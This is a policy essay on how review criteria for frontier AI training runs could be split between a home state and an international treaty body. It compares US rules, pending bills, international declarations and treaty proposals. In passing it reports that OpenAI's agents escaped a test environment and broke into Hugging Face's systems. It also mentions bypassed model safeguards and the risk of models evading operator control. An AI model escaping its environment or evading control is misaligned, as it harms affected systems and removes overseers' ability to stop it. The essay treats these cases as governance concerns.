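# Dividing Review Criteria Between National and International Approval of Frontier AI

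## Two approvals for one training run

Dual-key approval allows an activity to go ahead only if two separate authorities approve it. Some proposals for governing AI would apply this rule to the training of the most capable models. A developer would need permission from its home state, the state under whose law it trains the model, and from a body that governments set up by treaty. The home state's permission is the national key, and the treaty body's is the international key.

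In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A frontier training run is one at or near the highest current level of capability. Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so lawmakers often identify these runs by the amount of computation they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese technical framework both use a marker near 10²⁶ operations. It suggests a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as an international reference point.

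Computation is a rough proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some definitions add a test of the developer's size. A June 2026 draft of a US federal law, the Great American AI Act, would cover only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up with ample investment but no revenue yet could train a frontier model and fall outside that rule.

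### Who decides, on which criteria, on what evidence

Any approval has three parts, which are who decides, on which criteria, and on what evidence. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separates these parts. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The criterion is the model's advanced cyber capability, and the evidence comes from classified benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Each part could be changed without changing the others. For example, a later president could give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, add biological weapons to the criterion, or require the NSA to rely on outside auditors for evidence.

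A review criterion is a question that an approver may ask and whose answer can justify refusing approval or imposing a condition. In a dual-key regime, someone has to divide these questions between the two approvers, because even good rules on membership, voting or testing don't determine that division.

The debate over a proposed US standards body shows how questions about the decider, the evidence and the criteria get mixed up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects to the decider, because the companies would fund the body that examines them. It also objects to the evidence, because benchmarks saturate (models reach the top score, so scores no longer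 distinguish them) and nobody reports the uncertainty in the results. Finally, it warns of public distrust if the tests cover only the dangers that worry AI firms and security officials, and leave out jobs, privacy and inequality. This last objection is about criteria, and it would still apply to an independent board with excellent tests.

Two honest approvers applying the same criterion can reach opposite answers when the test results are uncertain. Approval before training makes this problem worse because there is no finished model to test. The approvers have to forecast whether the model could, for example, help someone design a pathogen, using the planned computation, the developer's safety measures and the behaviour of earlier models.

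### Four ways to divide the criteria

Drafters have four broad options.

| Division | Home state | International body | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criteria | Applies the full list | Applies the same list | Both authorities ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and either may refuse on that ground. |
| Narrow international list | Applies a wide list | Judges only catastrophic and cross-border risks | The home state looks at privacy, energy use and weapons, while the international body looks only at weapons and loss of control. |
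| Wide international list | Applies its own list | Judges social and economic effects as well | The international body refuses a run because the developer has no plan for sharing the benefits with poorer countries. |
| Review of regimes | Decides on every run | Judges the state's system and no individual run | The international body inspects a state's licensing office every three years and handles no developer's application. |

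Where both the home state and the international body can refuse a training run, developers can carry out only the runs that neither refuses. Adding to either authority's review criteria can therefore add refusals but never remove one. A narrow international list limits what outsiders can stop without reducing the home state's power to protect its own people.

If both authorities use the same criteria, international approval adds a second check but no new ground for refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that each authority wrongly clears one dangerous run in ten and wrongly refuses one safe run in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would clear only one dangerous run in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), but they would refuse 19 safe runs in a hundred (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both rely on the same test results from the same company, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and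 much of the extra safety disappears.

A narrow international list of review criteria needs a rule for which risks to include. The usual candidates are catastrophic risk, meaning possible harm above a stated threshold of deaths, damage or loss of control, and cross-border risk, meaning possible harm to people or states outside the home state. GCSP's commentary gives one such list, drawn from a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, which covers cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. GCSP overstates the agreement when it calls these risks undisputed, because the same commentary describes the last as the most debated and the hardest to define. The list's main attraction is that it is short enough for rival governments to discuss.

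A wide list of international criteria would give more countries a say in what matters to them. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have no national approval to withhold. If they care about jobs or access to the technology, they could raise those concerns only through the international body. However, a wide list would also give foreign states a veto over matters that the home state considers its own business, and the few states that host frontier developers have strong reasons to refuse that.

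Under review of regimes, only the home state decides on the run, so this is not strictly dual-key approval. It belongs in the comparison because a government that would never let foreigners veto a particular model might let them inspect its regulator, and because those inspectors need access to fewer company secrets. Its weakness is that an inspection every few years may expose a lax regulator only after a dangerous run has taken place.

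### What exists in December 2026

No dual-key regime for AI is in force. No international body has the power to approve or refuse a training run, and in the United States, home to several of the leading developers, national review is formally voluntary.

That review rests on the executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmarks and design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models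 remains hidden*.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes it as de facto licensing. The government had already used its power over developers in June, when it issued an export-control directive on Anthropic's models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats that directive as part of a wider shift of AI access into national security. Conner also notes that while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a bar would make it very hard for a second approver to review a model, because the developer could not share it.

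AI chief executives made a separate set of promises in an accord they signed at the White House in September. The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting. In early December it agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) adds in *White House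 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have in effect promised to produce evidence, but nobody has settled which findings would justify stopping a model or who would stop it.

Three bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

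- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

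The SAFE draft is also the one that would apply before a model's release. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on development inputs such as computing power. This comes closest to controlling training itself, although most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so an American developer could face more than one domestic authority before any treaty body became involved.

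Outside Washington, most rules don't require developers to get permission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will handle severe risks. A publication requirement does not, on its own, give a regulator the power to refuse permission.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal of 21 September 2026, is the nearest thing to a political mandate for an international key. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it at launch, together with the President of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and listed the absentees, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India and the two states with the strongest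 developers, the United States and China.

The appeal calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models pass certain levels of capability. The institution could convene states about a training run but could not stop it, because its functions do not include approval. The signatories also want oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a concern that a list of review criteria limited to catastrophe would leave out.

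The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a follow-up in November, promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Six governments, this time including France, signed it with ten companies and several civil-society groups. The framework would concentrate on loss of control and on misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention large-scale persuasion, which is on GCSP's list, so even short lists of extreme risks differ. "Competent national authorities" would set or at least recognise the safety standards, and would keep oversight. The signatories thus agreed to share methods and evidence but left the decision with each state.

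Anyone drafting a dual-key rule for AI must therefore draw on experience from other fields, such as nuclear, seabed, banking, water, merger and crop approvals. The first step is to list and sort the questions a reviewer could ask, so that they can be divided between the two authorities. The drafter then needs to decide what the international list should cover, and especially whether to limit it to catastrophic and cross-border risks. The drafter can then write it as a closed list, which the international body may not add to, and check whether the wording would prevent refusals that cite a permitted ground to hide another motive. The home state's own grounds need limits too, or that state could also undermine the agreement. The remaining steps are to address the risks that both authorities may examine, and then the cases in which their decisions or conditions contradict each other.

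## Sort the questions a reviewer could ask

An authority reviewing a frontier training run could ask about anything from mass-casualty weapons to the local water supply. Twelve questions cover most of these concerns.

- Biological and chemical weapons: could the model give someone serious help in making one?
- Offensive cyber capability: could the model exploit software flaws well enough to cause mass harm abroad, for example by shutting down hospitals or power grids?
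- Loss of human control: could the model act against its operators' wishes and keep them from stopping it?
- Automated AI research: could the model speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody could check them in time?
- Theft of model weights: could a spy or criminal copy the weights, the numbers that training produces? Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.
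- Staff security clearance: have the employees with access to the weights passed the home state's background checks?
- Foreign ownership: could a foreign government or investor control the developer?
- Export control: may the developer give foreigners access to the model or the technology behind it?
- Jobs and workplaces: how many people could lose work, and how might employers use the model to manage those who stay?
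- Consumer and child protection: could products that use the model mislead, cheat or endanger their users?
- Privacy: did the developer have the right to train on people's personal data, and could the model reveal it?
- Energy and siting: can the local grid, water supply and neighbours cope with the data centre?

Developers already test for some of these risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what 12 developers cover in their safety frameworks. Eleven cover biological threats, eleven cover some form of cyber threat, and six cover automated AI research. Loss of control appears under several names, including misalignment and autonomous replication. NVIDIA and Cohere also include discrimination, but no framework lists jobs, privacy or energy use.

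The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports a similar set of red lines among leading American and Chinese scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A drafter can see from this agreement which dangers people take seriously, but it doesn't follow that a foreign authority should be able to stop a training run because of them.

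### When states gain from cooperating

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that international cooperation takes considerable resources and that many AI issues don't need it. It uses four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

- Cross-border externalities are effects on people outside the state where a decision is made. A government that weighs only its own citizens' interests will tend to ignore them.
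- Regulatory arbitrage happens when a company moves to avoid stricter rules. Governments can play this game too. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes how both countries and companies use rules strategically to protect their interests.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some states can supervise AI much better than others. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, examine one cause, which is that regulating AI through computing power depends on which states have the data centres.
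- Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules to work together. Where they don't, Bengio and colleagues warn, markets can fragment and safety measures can become less effective.

Dennis and colleagues apply these factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international governance in five:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power
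- content provenance, meaning records of where a text or image came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols.

The benefits are lower or mixed in data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the paper's partner organisations, concludes that states should govern these four areas nationally or with less international involvement. Chips routinely cross borders, so the chip distribution result suggests that international trade in a product does not by itself justify international control of it.

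A drafter can't simply copy these ratings into a dual-key treaty, because Dennis and colleagues ask where states would gain by working together, and a review criterion goes further by giving an outsider the power to refuse approval. Most of the five strong areas concern how to gather evidence or manage risk, which states can work on together without sharing the decision. For example, two governments could agree on a test for biological weapons knowledge and still make separate decisions about the result.

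Three of the four factors also apply to almost any question. A developer might move to escape either labour law or weapons testing, some states will enforce either better than others, and companies would prefer compatible rules on both. States can respond to those problems without requiring a second approval for each run. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), for instance, propose certifying whole jurisdictions and suggest that states could restrict exports of specialised hardware to those without a certificate. A developer would then gain little by moving to an uncertified jurisdiction.

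Cross-border externalities are the best reason for an international veto, but that criterion is too broad on its own. Developers often train a model in one country and sell it in many others, so nearly every harm from AI can cross a border. The veto should depend on whether the other state could protect its people with its own laws. For example, a government can ban a foreign chatbot that gives dangerous advice to children, but it can't legislate away an epidemic that began in another country.

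Every question on the international list also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues count the loss of national sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations among the disadvantages of coordination. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* adds that strict rules are difficult to combine with wide participation. A veto is about as strict as a rule can be, so a drafter should have a good reason for including each question that could trigger one.

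### Three more tests for approval

Approval needs three tests beyond the factors in Dennis and colleagues' framework: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the developer or its government can show the evidence to foreigners.

Severity separates international questions from national ones less well than one might expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

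The experts estimated that five risks would remain above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, were each at 11%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, so a drafter who sent every potentially catastrophic risk to the international body would send it all 24.

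These figures summarise beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. A recession could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The legal threshold for catastrophe needs to be drafted separately, but keeping mass deaths apart from large financial losses helps to sort the questions.

The weight governments give to severity also depends on how worried they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its example. States accepted international inspections they might otherwise have considered expensive or intrusive, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The paper assumes that governments with a similar view of AI would care less about preserving sovereignty. That may be true of governments already willing to negotiate a limit on AI, but a drafter can't assume that every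 state with a frontier developer sees AI this way.

Whether a harm can be reversed affects how early a regulator needs to act. If a regulator can correct a problem when the developer releases a product, or soon afterwards, nobody needs to stop the training run. The case for early refusal is strongest where correction would come too late, as with a released pathogen or stolen weights. Many harms fall in between. A developer can withdraw a faulty model, for example, but Bengio and colleagues point out that repairs after deployment disrupt the services that use it.

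The evidence test is whether an international reviewer could see enough to reach a sound decision. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive security information that could leak to a rival. It finds verification mechanisms and protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals.

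Governments may even keep evidence from their own companies. The June export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). A government that won't explain its concern to the developer seems unlikely to explain it to a treaty body with foreign staff.

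### Apply the tests to each question

A drafter can apply the tests in order. A question is national if the run could not cause harm abroad, or if other states could prevent such harm themselves. It goes on the international list if the harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and hard for other states to prevent, and if foreign reviewers can see enough evidence to answer the question. If they can't, or if an earlier test is only partly met, the question is disputed.

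| Question | Harm abroad that other states can't prevent? | Severe? | Reversible? | Can foreign reviewers see enough? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, possibly mass deaths | No | Yes, if they see results without the dangerous details | International |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes, if essential services fail | Only partly | Yes, if they see results without details of unrepaired flaws | International |
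| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, in the worst cases | Perhaps not | Mostly | International |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, through the models that follow | Hard to reverse | Probably, if they don't need the research methods | International |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes, if the model is dangerous | No | Not the details of the defences | Disputed |
| Staff security clearance | Only if poor vetting leads to theft | Depends on what an insider takes | Depends on what an insider takes | No, the files are personal or secret | National |
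| Foreign ownership | Rarely | Mainly for the home state | Usually, through a forced sale | Partly | National |
| Export control | Rarely, though foreigners may lose access | Mainly for the home state | A refusal is, but a transfer may not be | Often not | National |
| Jobs and workplaces | Partly | Possibly very | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Consumer and child protection | Rarely | Yes for victims, but seldom on a mass scale | Not always | Yes | National |
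| Privacy | Rarely | Usually limited | Partly | Partly | National |
| Energy and siting | No | Mainly local | Partly | Yes | National |

"International" here means that the international body may ask the question. The home state may want to ask it too, and a treaty needs rules for when both do. The marks are judgements about typical cases, and some are more certain than others.

Of the four international rows, automated AI research has the weakest case for international review. Faster research is dangerous only because of what the next models can do and because it leaves less time to check them. A developer could also reasonably object to showing foreign reviewers the methods that give it a lead.

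Jobs are disputed for a different reason, which is that each government can regulate how its own employers use AI but can't stop foreign companies from using AI to undercut those employers. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also rated unemployment and inequality among the most persistent catastrophic risks. But job losses depend on decisions that thousands of employers make after a model is trained, so governments have more time to respond than they would in an epidemic. Whether that extra time justifies keeping jobs off the international list depends on the list's purpose.

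### A clear international question: biological weapons help

Suppose a developer in one state trains a model, a user in another state uses it to help make a contagious pathogen, and the infection reaches a third. The third state had no control over the training or the user. It could close its borders, but that might not keep the disease out, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

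The severity test gives the same answer. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% under current practices (confidence interval roughly 15% to 28%). That figure covers cyber and conventional weapons as well as biological ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

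All four factors from Dennis and colleagues also favour cooperation. The victims may live abroad, a developer could look for a state with weaker tests, few governments have the specialists to run good tests, and a common method would make results comparable.

Deciding what evidence to share is the hardest part. A test good enough to detect dangerous knowledge may contain some of it, so a drafter shouldn't give every member state the questions and the model's answers. The international body needs to know how well the model performed and whether the test was sound. A small group of vetted scientists could watch the test and report on both without circulating the details. This would give the body some evidence to judge, though weaker evidence than if every member could repeat the test.

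### A clear national question: consumer protection

Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. The harm could be grave and permanent, and the company may be foreign, but the state where the teenager lives can still set age limits, fine the company or block the service. The company can't escape those rules by moving its headquarters if it still wants customers in that state.

A reviewer of the training run would also struggle to prevent the harm. Developers can build a tutoring program and a companion chatbot from the same model, and may not have planned either when training begins. They decide on each product's design, warnings and age checks later. Refusing to approve the run would stop the useful products as well as the harmful one.

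Countries also disagree about what adults and children should be free to do online. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can leave governments less room to fit rules to their own cultures and institutions. An international consumer standard backed by a veto would either impose one country's view on the rest or be too vague to apply.

Regulators can share evidence such as complaints and product tests fairly easily, so consumer protection is a good subject for cooperation without a veto. Dennis and colleagues rate incident monitoring as an area where states gain strongly from international governance. A shared register of incidents would help a small state that lacks the staff to investigate a large foreign company, and the state could benefit from it without the power to stop the company's next training run.

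### A disputed question: weight security

Weight security passes every test except the one about evidence. If a thief copies a dangerous model in one state, people everywhere face the risk. The developer's safeguards then offer little protection, and deleting the original doesn't remove the stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues find fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard models whose weights are openly available, and a thief with a private copy has the same freedom to alter the model.

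Developers also have a reason to spend too little on protection. As Saeri and colleagues explain, securing its weights puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefits go to society at large. The home state may have a weaker version of the same problem, because strict enforcement slows domestic development and much of the benefit goes to other countries. This is a strong argument for letting those countries ask about security.

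However, a proper answer would describe how the developer divides its network, which employees can reach the weights, how it detects intruders and what the home state's intelligence services know about likely attackers. This would help a thief, and some governments represented on the international body may be trying to steal the weights. A leak from the body could therefore lead to the theft that its review was meant to prevent.

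*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how the problem arises in any strong inspection system. It would require inspectors' written approval before training runs above a set size. Its oversight body would have to maintain robust security and would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China. A run's size is probably safe to share in that way, but the plan of the developer's defences is not.

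The international body could reduce the difficulty by asking only whether the developer meets an agreed level of protection. It could accept a certificate from the home state or from an examiner whom both sides trust, and so would not learn how the developer meets that level. But a certificate from the home state would do little to reassure a government that doubts that state's honesty, and a trusted examiner would need access to the same secrets. The question therefore stays disputed, and a treaty needs a special rule for it.

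### Why sorting by subject goes wrong

Dividing review by subject instead of by question works badly when a treaty has to split power between two authorities, because a subject like "cyber" covers several different questions. A treaty might, for example, give cyber and biology to the international body and privacy and jobs to the home state. Executive Order 14409 defines its criterion by subject, as advanced cyber capability, which can work when one national agency decides everything.

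| Question about cyber | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Could the model help attackers disable power grids in other countries? | International |
| Could intruders steal the weights from the developer's network? | Disputed |
| Could local criminals use the model to defraud consumers? | National |
| Does the home state want the model's cyber skills for its own intelligence agencies? | National |

If the treaty gives all of cyber to one authority, that authority gets some questions that the tests would give to the other. If the international body gets all of it, foreign officials can ask about the developer's defences and the home state's intelligence plans. If the home state does, nobody abroad can object to a model that could disable their power grid.

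Subjects also overlap. Saeri and colleagues separate "weapons and cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities", but acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The overlap matters little in a survey, because researchers can put each risk in the category that fits best, but in a treaty each authority could claim the case under its own category.

The June export control order on Anthropic's models shows how a legal label can obscure the question that matters. The Commerce Department acted after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order barred foreign users, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department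 lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

The order applied to finished models, but a drafter would face the same problem with a training run. The case raised the question of whether foreigners may use an American model, which is for the United States to decide. It also raised the question of whether users can get round the safeguards and cause mass harm. That matters to people in every country, and a bypass that works for a foreign user also works for an American one. Sorting by subject would class the whole case as export control, and therefore as national, so an international body that sorted this way would never consider the safeguards.

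Asking "could this cause mass harm abroad?" is a better way to sort, but it is too loose to be a review criterion. A reviewer could count unemployment as "mass harm", or a data centre's carbon emissions as harm abroad. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the danger that a highly capable AI system governing above the level of local institutions could keep finding connections that justify a wider role, because the boundaries between policy areas are fuzzy. A treaty body staffed by people could do the same. Each question on the international list therefore has to name the harm and how the model could cause it, as "could the model give someone serious help in making a biological weapon?" does.

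## Decide whether the international list should stop at catastrophe

Whether job losses belong on the international list depends on what the list is for. A treaty could create the international body solely to stop training runs that might cause a catastrophe abroad, or it could also ask the body to protect people in other countries from unemployment, inequality and concentrated power.

The case for stopping at catastrophe is stronger, provided that the limit applies only to the grounds for refusing a training run. A treaty can provide for sharing the benefits of AI or keeping a register of incidents without making either one a ground for refusal. People who argue for a wide mandate often want the treaty to do more, which is different from wanting the international body to have more grounds for refusing a run.

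### Amodei and Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted states to be able to verify what frontier models can do. He proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. None of these proposals would require international approval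 of a training run.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, naming three global threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy.

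Amodei and Bengio agree on misuse and loss of control, so their lists differ only on concentration of power, and even there the gap is small. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also urged the world not to let one company or country hold all the power of AI. Bengio did not say that an international body should issue the licences, or that it should refuse one because a model would concentrate power. A drafter could accept Bengio's account of the threats and still write a list as narrow as the agreements Amodei wants.

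Governments were much further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against forcing countries to take sides.

### What the proposals would let an international body do

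Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give the organisation (IAIGO) the narrowest stated purpose, which is to prevent catastrophe. The mandate excludes privacy, bias and market regulation because Bayer thinks global agreement on them is still unattainable.

IAIGO's powers are also modest. It would keep a register of the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses high-risk models. If a developer broke the rules, IAIGO could remove the developer's API from the register or revoke access keys. These powers would control the use of a finished model but would not stop a training run. Bayer acknowledges that developers could avoid the register, for example by running a model in their own closed system.

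*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes broad powers for a narrow purpose. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at one hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in South Korea's law. The coalition behind the agreement would also restrict some AI research, locate existing AI chips and monitor their use.

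The MIRI paper notes that such a halt would also address mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't fear superintelligence might support it. A government that opposes the halt could object to these same wider effects. An approver whose only purpose is safety could still reshape the economy if its powers were strong enough, so a short list of criteria doesn't guarantee that the institution's effects will be limited.

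*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contains the proposal closest to dual-key approval. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would have their models, information security and internal governance audited. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The paper doesn't cover harm to the labour market, the environment or global equality. Scholefield and colleagues consider these risks important, but say the proposals they review don't directly apply to them.

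Two other proposals leave individual runs to national regulators. Trager and colleagues would have their certifying body check whether each state's regulation meets international standards. Participating states would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Trager and colleagues think the approach could reduce harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety.

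Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that national regulators might in time approve frontier training runs in advance. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems, and only states with a certified system could import advanced chips. Its dual mandate, modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would be to enforce safeguards and to promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits.

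*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes the widest treaty of those with a detailed design. A framework convention sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. This one would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. Possible protocols cover subjects such as access, benefit sharing, concentration, manipulation and military uses.

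The strong powers, however, are in the protocol on public safety and security. That protocol could leave low-risk AI alone and require licences under common standards for higher-risk AI. It could also restrict the development of very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory and prohibit building extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures exist.

| Proposal | Harms or aims covered | Power over an individual training run |
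|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Catastrophe | None, but controls access to finished models |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Premature superintelligence | Bans the largest runs and approves smaller ones |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Malicious use and malfunction, including loss of control | Can pause development |
| Trager and colleagues | From algorithmic bias to public safety | None, because it certifies states |
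| Belfield | Safety, security and benefit sharing | No approval power, because it monitors states |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Benefits, risks and legitimate decisions | Licences, a joint laboratory and bans, under the safety protocol |

The proposals that would give an international body power over individual training runs tie that power to safety. Proposals with wider aims either leave the runs to states or, like the one by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, put those aims in separate protocols. None of the six proposals sets out a power to refuse a run because of its effect on jobs or because poorer countries would gain too little.

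Government initiatives are less specific. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN in September to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he named loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, and "pervasive political and socio-economic disruption" as the risks. The last is much broader than anything on a catastrophe list, but Singapore offered no draft text and did not ask for a veto over training.

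Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's treaty on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). China describes the aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. That aim could cover almost any subject, but it does not by itself give the organization power to approve anything.

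### Reasons to stop at catastrophe

Bayer's main argument for a narrow mandate is that more states will accept it. Every extra ground for refusal gives a government another reason to fear for its companies or its domestic policies. The United States and China matter most, because a treaty without them would leave out the strongest developers.

A narrow subject doesn't guarantee consent, though. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a single class of weapons that almost every government condemns. Yet for decades US officials gave tepid and ambiguous answers when other countries asked for legally binding verification, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It describes a remark by President Trump as an abrupt challenge to that pattern. Kratsios also objected at the Security Council to a new global structure itself, so shortening the list would not answer his objection. Bayer's argument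 shows at most that a long list would make a difficult negotiation harder.

Rival governments also agree on little beyond the worst dangers. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist uses AI to start an epidemic, but they compete over whose technology other countries adopt. Kratsios offered allies a share in the benefits of American AI, while Fu Cong promoted China's approach of open-source models. If the international body could refuse a run because its benefits were unfairly distributed, it would be judging that competition, and each side would expect the other to use the criterion against it.

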